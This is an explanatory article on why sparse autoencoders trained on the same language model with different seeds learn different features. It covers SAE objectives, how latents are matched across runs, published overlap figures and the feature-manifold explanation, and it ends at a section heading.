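# Why sparse autoencoders trained on the same model find different features: the competing explanations

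## Sparse autoencoders and what a canonical set of features would be

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activity of a larger one as a sum of a few directions, chosen from a long learned list. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute what they do, use SAEs to look for the concepts inside language models. Many of them hoped that the list would be a full inventory of what the model represents. But SAEs trained on the same activity from different random starting weights learn lists that only partly overlap. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that only 30% of the entries were shared between training runs of a large SAE on the language model Llama 3 8B.

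### Activation vectors and superposition

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every layer, it represents each token as a list of numbers called an activation vector. In GPT-2 small, an early model that many SAE studies use, the main activation vector has 768 numbers, so it is a point in a 768-dimensional space. Later layers receive only these vectors, so anything the model has computed so far about a token and its context must be encoded in them.

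Researchers first tried to read such vectors one number at a time, in layers where each number is the output of one neuron, and found that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. SAEs rest on a different account, given in *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022). A feature is a property that the model represents, such as the text being in French. *Toy Models of Superposition* treats each feature as a direction in activation space, which need not line up with any neuron. If feature $i$ has direction $w_i$ and is present with strength $x_i$, the activation vector is the sum $\sum_i x_i w_i$.

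A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ directions at right angles to one another, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with $n$. A model can therefore store more features than it has neurons if some interference is acceptable, meaning that when one feature is active, the others look faintly active too. This arrangement is called superposition.

An example from the survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, shows why superposition can work. Suppose three features lie in a plane, with their directions 120 degrees apart. If only the first is active, with strength $t$, then reading the vector along the three directions gives $t$, $-t/2$ and $-t/2$. A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, removes the two false readings, and recovery is exact. But if all three features are active with equal strength,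 their directions cancel, and the result is the same zero vector as when no feature is active. Superposition therefore depends on sparsity, meaning that few features are active at once. Elhage and colleagues saw this dependence in small networks. With five features and two dimensions, a network stored only the two most important features, at right angles. When the features were active rarely enough, it stored all five as a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues also warned that it was very unclear how far these toy results carry over to real networks.

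### How an SAE takes a vector apart

If a model does store its features this way, someone who has only the activation vectors must estimate the directions from them. An SAE attempts this with two steps, an encoder and a decoder. In the notation of Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, slightly simplified:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

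Here $x$ is the activation vector, with $n$ numbers, and $f(x)$ is a much longer list of $m$ numbers, most of which the function $\sigma$ sets to zero. Each of the $m$ entries belongs to one latent. The encoder determines whether latent $i$ fires and how strongly. The decoder then multiplies column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$, the latent's decoder direction, by that strength and adds the result to the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. The full set of decoder directions is the dictionary, and the researcher chooses its size $m$ in advance. For example, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) mostly used 16,384 latents for GPT-2's 768 dimensions and allowed 64 of them to fire on each token.

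A latent is a unit of the SAE, while a feature is a property that the model itself represents. Many papers use the two words interchangeably, but it is an open question whether any given latent matches a feature.

Training adjusts the weights to lower a loss with two parts:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x))$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes latent activity, with weight $\lambda$. Without some constraint on activity, the SAE could copy its input in infinitely many ways, because it has more latents than the input has dimensions.

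Ideally, training would penalise L0, the number of active latents. But most small changes to the weights leave L0 unchanged, and the rest make it jump, so it provides no gradient to follow. The older method instead penalises L1, the sum of the activations, which does provide a gradient but makes the activations too small. If one latent with a decoder direction of length 1 has to reproduce a component of size $a$, its best activation $f$ minimises $(a - f)^2 + \lambda f$, which gives $f = a - \lambda/2$. Every active latent therefore falls short of the right value by the same amount. Training could also halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by halving all the activations and doubling the length of the decoder directions. Researchers prevent this by holding every decoder direction to length 1.

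TopK SAEs do not use the penalty. In the version from Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, the encoder keeps the $k$ largest activations on each input and sets the others to zero, so the main loss is just the reconstruction error. This removes the shrinkage and lets the researcher choose L0 directly. The drawback is that every token gets the same number of latents, whether it is a full stop or a word dense with meaning.

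Neither recipe contains a term for finding the model's features. A lower loss means a closer or sparser reconstruction, and researchers hope that this also yields the features. Gao and colleagues point out in a footnote that an infinitely wide SAE with $k = 1$ could reconstruct every vector perfectly by using a separate latent for each point in the space, but such a dictionary would reveal nothing about the model's features.

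### What "canonical" means

Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique (there is only one such set), complete (it leaves out no feature) and atomic (no member breaks down into smaller members). They have in mind something roughly like a chemist's list of the elements. SAE dictionaries vary in several ways, and each kind of variation casts doubt on a different one of these properties.

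Variation between seeds (the numbers that fix the random starting weights) bears on uniqueness, because when two runs differ only in seed, neither dictionary has a better claim to be the right one. It also bears a little on completeness. Paulo and Belrose found latents with clear explanations that appeared in only one run, which suggests that any single run misses some features.

Variation between dictionary sizes is more of a problem for completeness and atomicity. A smaller dictionary is incomplete if a larger one has latents for information it leaves out. The larger one is not atomic if it has a latent for "blue square" where the smaller one has "blue" and "square". Leask and colleagues tested for both problems by moving latents between SAEs (stitching) and by training SAEs on the decoder directions of other SAEs (meta-SAEs). They concluded that no single dictionary size gives a canonical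 set, and said they were unsure whether canonical units exist.

There is recent evidence on the other side. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, trained SAEs of many sizes on two embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector. About 70% of the latents in their 4,000-latent SAEs had a match in every larger SAE, up to 131,000 latents. Most of these latents therefore persist as SAE size increases, but this does not by itself show that SAEs trained with different seeds find the same features.

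SAEs also differ in architecture. An L1 SAE and a TopK SAE minimise different losses, so differences between their dictionaries may come from the assumptions built into each architecture. Calling one of the two dictionaries canonical would require an argument that its architecture suits the model better.

Agreement between runs would not be enough to make a set of features canonical either. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) distinguishes whether runs agree from whether the dictionary holds the true features. Researchers can check agreement on a real model, but they can't check for the true features without already knowing them. If runs disagree badly, they cannot all have recovered the true features, but runs that agree could all have learned the same wrong features.

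### Reordering, which does not count

One harmless difference between dictionaries is the order of their latents, which is arbitrary. Paulo and Belrose describe a "shuffled" SAE, made by putting the rows of a trained SAE's encoder matrix in a random order and rearranging the decoder columns (and any encoder biases) to match. The weights look very different, but every input still gives exactly the same reconstruction from the same latents. A dictionary of $m$ latents has $m!$ such orderings, all with the same loss. Because of this permutation symmetry, two runs that had learned identical latents would almost certainly list them in different orders.

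ReLU networks have a similar freedom of scale. Multiplying a latent's encoder weights and bias by a positive number and dividing its decoder direction by the same number leaves the output unchanged. Fixing the decoder directions at length 1 removes this freedom. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, therefore count two dictionaries as equivalent when their directions line up after reordering and rescaling. So anyone comparing runs has to pair up the latents first, and only the disagreement that remains needs explaining.

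### What the loss permits and where a run ends

Under some conditions, two dictionaries must agree even if they have far more latents than dimensions. Song and colleagues adapt a theorem from earlier work on sparse coding. Suppose that every activation vector is a sum of at most $k$ directions from a fixed list, that no two different combinations of $k$ or fewer give the same vector, and that the data cover enough of the combinations. Then any two dictionaries of the same size that meet these conditions and reconstruct the data perfectly, with $k$ active latents, are the same up to order and scale. Under similar assumptions, Peng and colleagues prove the broader result that a dictionary that describes the vectors exactly with fewer latents than the true one must use at least twice as many at once on some input.

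So when real runs disagree, one of the conditions has failed. The activations may not be sums of a few fixed directions, the researcher may have chosen the wrong $m$ or $k$, or the training run may not have reached the best dictionary. These possibilities fall under two separate questions. The first is why several different dictionaries have equal or nearly equal loss. The second is why a training run ends at one dictionary rather than another.

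The loss can be pictured as a curve, with all possible dictionaries laid out along a horizontal line, ignoring reordered copies, and the loss of each plotted as a height above it. Training starts at a point set by the random seed and moves downhill.

- An *exact tie* is a pair of valleys whose floors are at the same height, or a single valley with a flat floor. The loss gives no reason to prefer one point on the floor to another, and the starting weights settle the matter.
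- A *near tie* is a pair of valleys whose floors differ by a hair. One dictionary is better, but the difference is so small that the noise of training, or a slightly different sample of text, can outweigh it.
- A *poor minimum* is a hollow partway up the slope. A much deeper valley exists elsewhere, but every small step out of the hollow leads uphill or along the level, so training stays put.

Suppose activations are spread evenly around a circle, with ten latents to cover them. Rotating all ten by the same small angle changes the dictionary but not the loss, so the original and rotated dictionaries are in an exact tie. If the activations are slightly denser on one side of the circle, some angles give a slightly lower loss than others, and the exact tie becomes a near tie.

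*A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) gives a worked example of the poor minimum. It has two features at right angles that never occur together, and an SAE with two latents, only one of which may fire at a time. The right solution gives each feature its own latent and has a loss of 0. In the poor minimum, the first latent fires for both features, with a decoder direction halfway between them, and the second never fires. Each feature is reconstructed as half of itself plus half of the other, which gives a squared error of 1/2 per feature and a total loss of 1. Yet the gradient of the loss is zero for both the encoder and the decoder. Slightly changing the silent latent has no effect, because the first latent is still the one that fires.

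Tang and colleagues also find different solutions with exactly equal loss. In their simplified setting, features almost never overlap and the loss measures only reconstruction error. An SAE with more latents than there are features can then reach zero loss in many ways, some of which recover none of the true features.

The distinction matters in practice because longer training or a better optimiser may get a run out of a poor minimum but can't resolve an exact tie. The two cases can't always be told apart from the final loss, because two runs can also get stuck in different poor minima with about the same loss.

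In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on synthetic data with nested features, where one feature occurs only together with another. Theory for the two-feature case predicts that the best possible dictionary merges them. None of the 200 training runs, each from an independent start, merged the features or recovered the full true dictionary. All of them reconstructed the data almost perfectly, but with roughly ten times too many active latents. The runs covered only ten of the 165 planned settings, so the result may not hold generally, but it shows that a proof about the best dictionary may not describe the dictionaries that training produces.

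### Four explanations

There are four competing explanations for why sparse autoencoders trained with different seeds find different features. The first is that some of what the model represents is continuous, such as a year or a colour, or fills a flat region with no preferred axes, and each run divides it at different, equally good places. The second is that features combine and nest, so a dictionary may list the parts, the wholes or a mixture, and runs differ in which they list. The third is that good dictionaries exist, but training stops in local minima before reaching them. The fourth is that the sparsity objective does not fit how the model represents things, so even the best dictionary is partly an artifact of the method.

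*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) gives a reason to take the last of these seriously. It shows that with an L1 penalty, an optimal dictionary never contains a latent that is active only when another is. If a model represents "dog" only on inputs where it also represents "animal", such a dictionary can't contain both features unaltered. This mismatch need not make seeds disagree, because the objective could have a single wrong optimum that every run reaches. To explain the disagreement, this account also needs either several equally good optima or runs that end in poor local minima.

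The four explanations are also compatible. Continuous features, compound features and a badly fitting objective mainly address the question about the loss, while local minima address the question about training, and a full account of one unstable latent might need both. Different explanations can also apply to different latents in the same dictionary. For example, a latent that fires on the years 1910 to 1925 may be an arbitrary division of a continuous feature, one that fires on "blue square" may be a compound, and one that fires on a rare word fragment may be the result of a training run that stopped at a local minimum.

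## How much features differ between training runs

Published estimates of the share of latents that two training runs have in common range from under 2% to over 90%. Some of this variation reflects real differences between models and between SAEs, and the rest comes from how researchers count shared latents.

### How researchers compare two dictionaries

The usual measure of similarity between two latents is the cosine similarity of their decoder directions, $a$ and $b$. Every decoder direction has length 1, so this is the dot product $a \cdot b$. It is 1 when the directions are the same and 0 when they are at right angles. In a space with many dimensions, unrelated directions are nearly always close to right angles. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) reports that two random directions in the 512 dimensions of Pythia-70M, a small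 open language model, have an average absolute cosine similarity of only 0.035.

Researchers pair up the latents in one of two ways. *Nearest-neighbour matching* pairs each latent in the first run with the most similar latent in the second, so several latents can share a partner. *Hungarian matching* uses the Hungarian algorithm to find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. With either method, most researchers count a pair as a match only if its cosine similarity is at least 0.7, which means an angle of at most about 46 degrees.

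Suppose two runs, A and B, have three latents each, with these cosines between them:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| A2 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| A3 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 |

Nearest-neighbour matching from run A pairs both A1 and A2 with B1, and A3 with B3. Two of the three pairs clear 0.7, so the overlap is 67%. Starting from run B, only B1 has a partner above 0.7, so the overlap is 33%. Hungarian matching can use B1 only once, and the highest total similarity it can reach is 1.55, from the pairs A1–B1, A2–B2 and A3–B3. Only the first pair clears the threshold, so the overlap is again 33%. Without a threshold, the average similarity is 0.65 for nearest neighbours from run A and 0.52 for Hungarian matching.

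In real dictionaries, two latents seldom share a best match like this. Gerasimov and colleagues tried both methods on their SAEs and got almost the same set of matched latents, and Paulo and Belrose also found little difference. Nearest-neighbour matching takes much less time and memory, though. A blog post from EleutherAI, the research group where Paulo and Belrose work, reports that Hungarian matching of two SAEs with 131,000 latents took eight hours and more than 300 GB of memory.

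Requiring the encoder to match as well makes more difference. Paulo and Belrose run the Hungarian algorithm twice, once on the decoder directions and once on the encoder weights. They count a latent as shared only if both runs give it the same partner and both cosines are at least 0.7. Jedryszek and Crook scored the same SAEs by this strict rule and by a loose one that uses only the nearest decoder direction. On Pythia-70M, just under 10% of latents counted as shared by the loose rule and under 2% by the strict one. On MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits, the figures were 48% and 1.7%.

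The 0.7 threshold is a convention, but some evidence supports it. According to the EleutherAI post, it excludes over 99% of the latents whose encoder and decoder matchings disagree. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, tested the threshold by randomly rotating one of two dictionaries, which preserves the angles within it but destroys any correspondence with the other. No latent then had a match at 0.7. In the unrotated dictionaries, matched latents fired on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, while the second-best candidate had a correlation of 0.03 or less.

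Matched latents with a higher cosine similarity also had more similar explanations. *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026), the later version of their position paper, used a language model to explain each latent in a matched pair and rate the similarity of the two explanations from 1 to 10. Pairs with a cosine above 0.58 averaged 8.3, and pairs between 0.34 and 0.58 averaged 4.1. Even so, a cosine of exactly 0.7 is a loose match, because projecting one direction onto the other captures only $0.7^2$, or about half, of its squared length.

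### How many latents two runs share

In 2024, seed dependence looked like a minor problem. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor et al., 2024) found that SAEs trained on GPT-2 small with an L1 penalty learned similar latents regardless of seed. Latents differed a lot between seeds only in a variant trained to preserve the model's final output, with no term for reconstructing activations.

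Paulo and Belrose then tested TopK SAEs. Their main experiment used the sixth MLP (the feedforward part of a layer) of Pythia-160M, with 32,768 latents and 8 billion tokens of training text. Both runs used the same text in the same order and differed only in their starting weights. By the strict rule, they shared 42% of their latents. The 30% for Llama 3 8B comes from an SAE with 131,000 latents. The version published at ICLR 2026 keeps both figures. The earlier EleutherAI post gave 53% for what appears to be the same Pythia set-up, so a difference of ten points should not be given much weight.

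Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs and found that about 35% of latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight. This share fell slowly as they added runs, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted the decline better than one that goes to zero. This suggests that some latents practically never recur, though it is an extrapolation from nine runs.

Overlap also depends on the training settings. Longer training raised it, at least up to a point, and a larger $k$ lowered it. Later studies also found less overlap at larger $k$. In Gerasimov and colleagues' SAEs on GPT-2, raising $k$ from 32 to 80 cut the share of latents that reappear in nearly every run from 62% to 50%. Lim and colleagues found a much sharper drop on Pythia-70M. They trained three SAEs at each value of $k$, and the share of latents with a match in both other runs was 64% at $k = 64$, 56% at $k = 128$ and 3% at $k = 256$.

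The effect of dictionary size is less clear, because it varies across the models and layers tested. Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries overlap less and concluded that SAEs diverge with scale. Gerasimov and colleagues found a similar pattern at layer 7 of Pythia-160M, where going from 16,384 to 65,536 latents raised the share of latents that almost never reappear from 6% to 47%. At layer 4 of GPT-2, however, the same change lowered that share from 22% to 9%.

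### Reappearance across 96 runs

A comparison of two runs gives one number for the whole dictionary. To get a number for each latent, Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs at layer 7 of GPT-2. They took one run as the anchor and counted, for each latent $i$ in it, how many of the other 95 runs contained a decoder direction with a cosine of at least 0.7. If that count is $X_i$, the latent's estimated reappearance rate is

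$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{X_i}{95}$$

A latent counts as stable if $\hat{p}_i$ is at least 0.95, which means it has a match in at least 91 of the 95 runs. It counts as unstable if $\hat{p}_i$ is at most 0.05, which means it has a match in at most four.

The mean reappearance rate was about 0.75. About 52% of latents were stable and 10% were unstable. The rates cluster at the two extremes, but the remaining 38% of latents fall in between. For the mean to be 0.75, these must reappear in roughly 60% of runs on average. An explanation that sorts latents into real features and accidents would not easily account for them.

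The shares vary widely between models and layers. With 16,384 latents, the unstable share in GPT-2 was 22% at layer 4 and 3% at layer 10. In Gemma-2 2B, a larger and newer model, it never exceeded about 4% at any layer or dictionary size tested. In the comparison across models, the shares for layer 7 of GPT-2 with 16,384 latents are 8% unstable and 45% stable, which differ from the main figures by several percentage points.

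### Why the headline figures disagree

Paulo and Belrose's 42% is the share of latents with a match in one other run, while Gerasimov and colleagues' 52% is the share with a match in nearly all of 95 runs, which is a much harder test. The 42% should instead be compared with the mean reappearance rate of 0.75, which is the chance that a randomly chosen latent has a match in a randomly chosen other run.

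| Study | Activations | Latents | What counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M, MLP | 32,768 | Encoder and decoder match in one other run | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, MLP | 131,000 | Same | 30% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, residual stream | 16,384 | Decoder match in one other run, on average | 75% |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70M, residual stream | 8,192 | Decoder match in both of two other runs | 64% |
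| Jedryszek and Crook | Pythia-70M, residual stream | 16,384 | Decoder match | under 10% |
| Song and colleagues | Pythia-160M, residual stream | 16,384 | Average cosine after Hungarian matching | 0.80 |

Part of the gap between 42% and 75% must come from the matching rule, since Gerasimov and colleagues ignore the encoder. The size of that part is uncertain. Jedryszek and Crook's double scoring suggests that it could be large, but the encoder and decoder similarities were strongly correlated in Paulo and Belrose's SAEs, which limits how much the rule can matter.

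Paulo and Belrose mostly used activations from the output of an MLP, while Gerasimov and colleagues used the residual stream, the running vector to which every part of the model adds its output. This choice had no consistent effect in Paulo and Belrose's experiments, where overlap was higher for MLPs than for the residual stream on GPT-2 but not on Pythia. The two studies also used different models and dictionary sizes. Paulo and Belrose trained on eight times as much text, which should have narrowed the gap.

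The 0.80 from Song and colleagues is an average similarity, so it can't be converted into a share of matched latents. Every pair could have a cosine of 0.80 and clear the threshold, or three quarters of the pairs could be identical and the rest nearly unrelated, at 0.20. The figure is also a best case, because Song and colleagues tried several training settings for each type of SAE and reported the setting with the highest agreement.

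Two of the studies in the table disagree sharply even though they used the same layer of the same model. Lim and colleagues found that 64% of latents matched in both of the other runs, while Jedryszek and Crook found under 10% with an easier test. An easier test should find more matches, so the difference must come from how they trained the SAEs. Jedryszek and Crook's dictionaries were twice as large. Training length can also make this much difference. Excluding latents that matched in only one of the other two runs, Lim and colleagues found that 15% were stable after 50 million tokens and 76% after a billion. Match percentages are therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the SAEs were trained.

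### Which latents fail to reappear

Unstable latents fire less often than stable ones. In Gerasimov and colleagues' main experiment, the average unstable latent fired on 0.18% of tokens and the average stable one on 0.44%. Song and colleagues found the same tendency on Pythia-160M. Latents that fired at most 2.4 times per million tokens had an average cosine similarity of 0.51 with their partners in the other run, while those that fired more than 26,700 times per million averaged 0.96.

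However, rarity does not fully explain which latents are unstable. Paulo and Belrose found many unmatched latents that fired more often than latents with a counterpart in every run. Lim and colleagues tested how well firing rate alone predicts stability. On Pythia-70M, a randomly chosen stable latent ranked above a randomly chosen unstable one 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On GPT-2, firing rate predicted stability no better than guessing.

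A different property, which Lim and colleagues call neighbour crowding, worked much better. It is a latent's average cosine with its ten nearest neighbours in its own dictionary. It ranked the pair correctly 82% of the time, and the crowded latents were the stable ones. Lim and colleagues had expected the opposite, because they thought every run would have to find an isolated direction, while a crowded region would leave room to place the latents differently. Matched latents in the most crowded regions also agreed best on which tokens they fire on, which suggests that crowded latents don't appear stable merely from having more nearby directions to match by accident.

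Stable and unstable latents also differ in content. Gerasimov and colleagues had a language model write an explanation for each latent. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the explanations for unstable latents and 11% of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% for unstable latents and 32% for stable ones. A typical unstable latent fires on words that begin with "Tro", and a typical stable one fires on "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose. Given only the explanations and some labelled examples, GPT-5 correctly classified 88 of 100 latents as stable or unstable.

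Many unstable latents still have good explanations. One of Paulo and Belrose's examples fires on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation predicted well where it would fire. But the latent matched to it in the other run had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 with it and fired on single characters inside longer words.

To find out how much unstable latents matter, Gerasimov and colleagues set the activations of $N$ randomly chosen stable latents to zero and measured how much explained variance the reconstruction lost. They then did the same with $4N$ unstable latents, to make up for their lower activity. This more than offsets the difference in firing rate, since four latents at 0.18% fire more often in total than one at 0.44%. Removing the unstable latents still lowered explained variance only slightly, while removing a quarter as many stable ones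 lowered it a lot.

They also replaced GPT-2's activations with the damaged reconstruction and measured the model's next-token prediction loss. Similarly, removing the unstable latents changed the loss modestly, while removing the stable ones changed it much more.

Unstable latents are probably useful for reconstruction. Gerasimov and colleagues built a new SAE from latents that recur in many runs, then trained it briefly. Some of those latents moved towards directions that recur less often, which suggests that such directions help with reconstruction. The researchers also found that unstable latents from different runs occupy much the same subspace, even though the individual directions differ.

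### SAEs on a model that has learned nothing

High-scoring explanations of latents are weak evidence that an SAE has found something the model learned. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with randomized weights. In many settings, especially with larger models, explanations of the latents scored about as well as they did for the trained models.

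A random network still turns the same token into similar vectors each time it appears, so an SAE can learn a latent for that token, and a language model can easily explain that latent. Heap and colleagues found that latents from random models tended to fire on one or a few tokens, whereas those from trained models became less tied to particular tokens in later layers. When they replaced the token vectors with fresh noise at every occurrence, the explanations scored close to chance.

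Stability between runs does distinguish a trained model from a random one. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, using the same settings as for the trained one. Across a wide range of matching thresholds, the share of stable latents fell sharply and most latents were unstable, although many explanations still scored well. So the agreement between runs on the trained model can't come only from the SAE method. It depends on something GPT-2 acquired in training. That may not be a set of separate features, because any structure that leads different runs to the same directions would produce the same result.

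### What distorts the measurement

Two runs can differ in their starting weights, the order of their training batches, or both. Paulo and Belrose, Song and colleagues, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues all changed the starting weights but kept the data order fixed. Lim and colleagues suspect that a shared order makes runs easier to match. If so, runs that differ in both would agree less than the runs in these studies.

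Starting every run with the same decoder directions can completely hide the differences between runs. In *Ablating Archetypes*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) examined archetypal SAEs, which build each decoder direction from the centres of clusters in the data and had a reputation for stability. The original experiments on them started every run with the same decoder directions, so the dictionaries agreed perfectly before training.

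Brzozowski and Chung gave the runs different starting points and tracked the average cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) between each latent and its nearest neighbour in the other run. Archetypal SAEs, which are supposed to be stable, converged more slowly than ordinary TopK SAEs. After 50 million tokens, the distance was about 0.35 for archetypal SAEs and 0.17 for TopK SAEs. Agreement between SAEs in Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection, is poor evidence about independent runs because, as Paulo and Belrose learned from its developers, every SAE in it started from the same seed.

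Dead latents never fire, so they lower the overlap without reflecting a difference in features. At $k = 256$, 69% of the latents in Lim and colleagues' SAEs were dead. Leaving out the inactive latents raised the stable share from 3% to about 16%. That is still far below the 64% at $k = 64$, where almost none were dead, so dead latents explain only part of the drop.

Percentages can also make an improvement look larger than it is. Jedryszek and Crook added a penalty on the size of the SAE's weights, and the shared portion of live latents rose from under 2% to about 35%. But at $k = 40$ the penalty left only about 1,700 of 16,384 latents alive, so the number of shared latents rose from at most 330 to about 600, a much smaller increase than the seventeenfold rise in the percentage.

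The last distortion comes from cosine similarity itself. The activations of a language model usually don't centre on zero. Suppose two vectors are $\mu + u$ and $\mu + v$, where $\mu$ is the average activation and $u$ and $v$ are what distinguishes them. If $u$ and $v$ both have length $r$ and are at right angles to each other and to $\mu$, then

$$\cos(\mu + u,\ \mu + v) = \frac{\lVert \mu \rVert^2}{\lVert \mu \rVert^2 + r^2}$$

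If $\mu$ is twice as long as $r$, the cosine is 0.8, and the two vectors would count as a match even though they share only the mean. At layer 6 of Pythia-160M, Brzozowski and Chung measured an average cosine between cluster centres of 0.362 on the raw activations and 0.002 after subtracting the mean.

Those figures are for cluster centres, not for the latents of a trained SAE. An ordinary SAE has a decoder bias that can absorb the average, so its decoder directions don't need to contain it. In Jedryszek and Crook's unpenalised SAEs with $k = 40$, the average absolute cosine between two latents from the same dictionary was 0.043, barely above the 0.035 for random directions. The problem is therefore serious for methods that keep their directions close to the data, such as archetypal SAEs, but it probably adds little to the overlap figures for ordinary SAEs.

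### Facts that any explanation must fit

- Different starting weights are enough to produce different dictionaries, even with the same data in the same order.
- On trained models, a large share of latents often reappears in nearly every run, while others almost never do. Many fall in between.
- On a model with random weights, the stable share collapses.
- Overlap rises with longer training and falls with larger $k$. The effect of dictionary size varies between models and layers.
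- Unstable latents tend to fire less often, respond more to spelling than to meaning, and contribute less to reconstruction and prediction. Some nevertheless have clear explanations.
- In TopK SAEs, latents with close neighbours in their own dictionary are *more* likely to reappear.

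## Arbitrary cut points on curved feature manifolds

Temperature, colour and time vary continuously, so any division of them into ranges is partly arbitrary. If a language model represents such a quantity along a curve, an SAE has to divide the curve among separate latents, and different runs may divide it differently. Paulo and Belrose mentioned this possibility when they reported the seed effect. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) develop it into a general explanation in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, arguing that latents can tile the same curve in several ways, so different starting weights may give different but equally valid dictionaries.

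The argument has three premises:

- Models represent some features as feature manifolds, which are continuous and often curved sets of activation vectors.
- An SAE tiles a feature manifold with latents that each fire on one region of it.
- The loss is the same wherever the borders between the regions fall.

If all three premises hold, the starting weights determine where the borders fall, and neither of two runs has a better dictionary than the other. The first two premises are true of some features. The third is exactly true only in special cases, and even then the usual way of matching latents would miss most of the resulting differences.

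### Continuous features in language models

The best-tested example of a feature manifold is the count of characters in a line. To continue text with fixed-width lines, a model needs to track the length of the current line. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, does this. They averaged its activations for each count from 1 to 150. The 150 averages trace a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variance. Shifting an activation from the average for one count to the average for another changed the model's prediction of a line break, so the model uses this information.

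Researchers have found other curves and surfaces. Bhalla and colleagues plotted activations from Llama 3.1 8B for colours, temperatures, ages and years, and in each case nearby points had similar meanings. *Sky sphere representation in language models* (2026) reports that Mistral Large 2's activations for 38 stars and other night-sky objects lie on a sphere. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) describes curved manifolds for the mean and spread of a series of random numbers that a model has read, both of which are strictly continuous quantities.

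However, a smooth curve through a set of average activations does not show that the model uses the points between them. The standard example is the days of the week, whose activations lie in calendar order around a ring. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) moved an activation around this ring in equal steps at an early layer of Llama 3.1 8B. The model's later activations and its output changed little near each day and quickly between days.

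If the ring were continuous, the stretch between Tuesday and Wednesday might represent the time of day. Gupta and colleagues found that adding a clock time to the sentence moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees around the ring, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as far. Pushing the activation halfway to the next day changed the hour the model predicted by at most about a minute. An equally large push along a different direction, which separates early from late times, changed it by one to two hours.

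So the weekday ring looks more like seven separate states that happen to lie in a circle. Gupta and colleagues point out that weekdays are already discrete, and they did not test colours or other continuous quantities. Their result removes the most familiar example of the first premise but does not refute the premise itself.

Gurnee and colleagues also found direct evidence of tiling. They used a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that covers several layers at once, and found ten latents for the character count. One fires at roughly 35 to 55 characters and another at 45 to 65, and the ranges widen as the count rises. For most counts, two latents are active, and the ten together closely reproduce the whole curve.

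Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, looked for similar families in public SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. They found latents for particular depths of nested brackets, including one that fires at depth zero and one that peaks at the greatest depth. They found no orderly family for the size of numbers. None of the 20 most relevant latents rose or fell steadily with magnitude, although a linear probe could partly recover it from the activations.

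### A ring of latents on a circle

The third premise is easiest to examine on a circle. Suppose the activation vectors are spread evenly around a circle of radius 1, and a TopK SAE has $n$ latents, only one of which can fire at a time. Let the decoder directions be equally spaced around the circle, and let each latent's encoder direction equal its decoder direction.

For any point, the latent with the closest direction then has the largest activation, so it is the one that fires. If the angle between the point and this direction is $t$, the activation is $\cos t$ and the squared error is $\sin^2 t$. Each latent covers the angles up to $\pi/n$ on either side of it, so the mean squared error is

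$$E_n = \frac{n}{2\pi}\int_{-\pi/n}^{\pi/n} \sin^2 t \, dt = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{n}{2\pi}\sin\frac{2\pi}{n}\right)$$

This is about 0.18 for four latents, 0.05 for eight and 0.013 for 16. Equal spacing is the best arrangement because the total error in a region grows roughly with the cube of its width, so widening one region and narrowing another adds more error than it removes. *Uniform distributions on curves and quantization* (2018) proves that equal spacing is also best in a closely related problem, where each fixed point represents everything near it and cannot be scaled up or down.

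The formula for the error depends on the number of latents but not on the starting angle, so rotating all the latents together leaves the error exactly the same.

### Rotated rings usually still match

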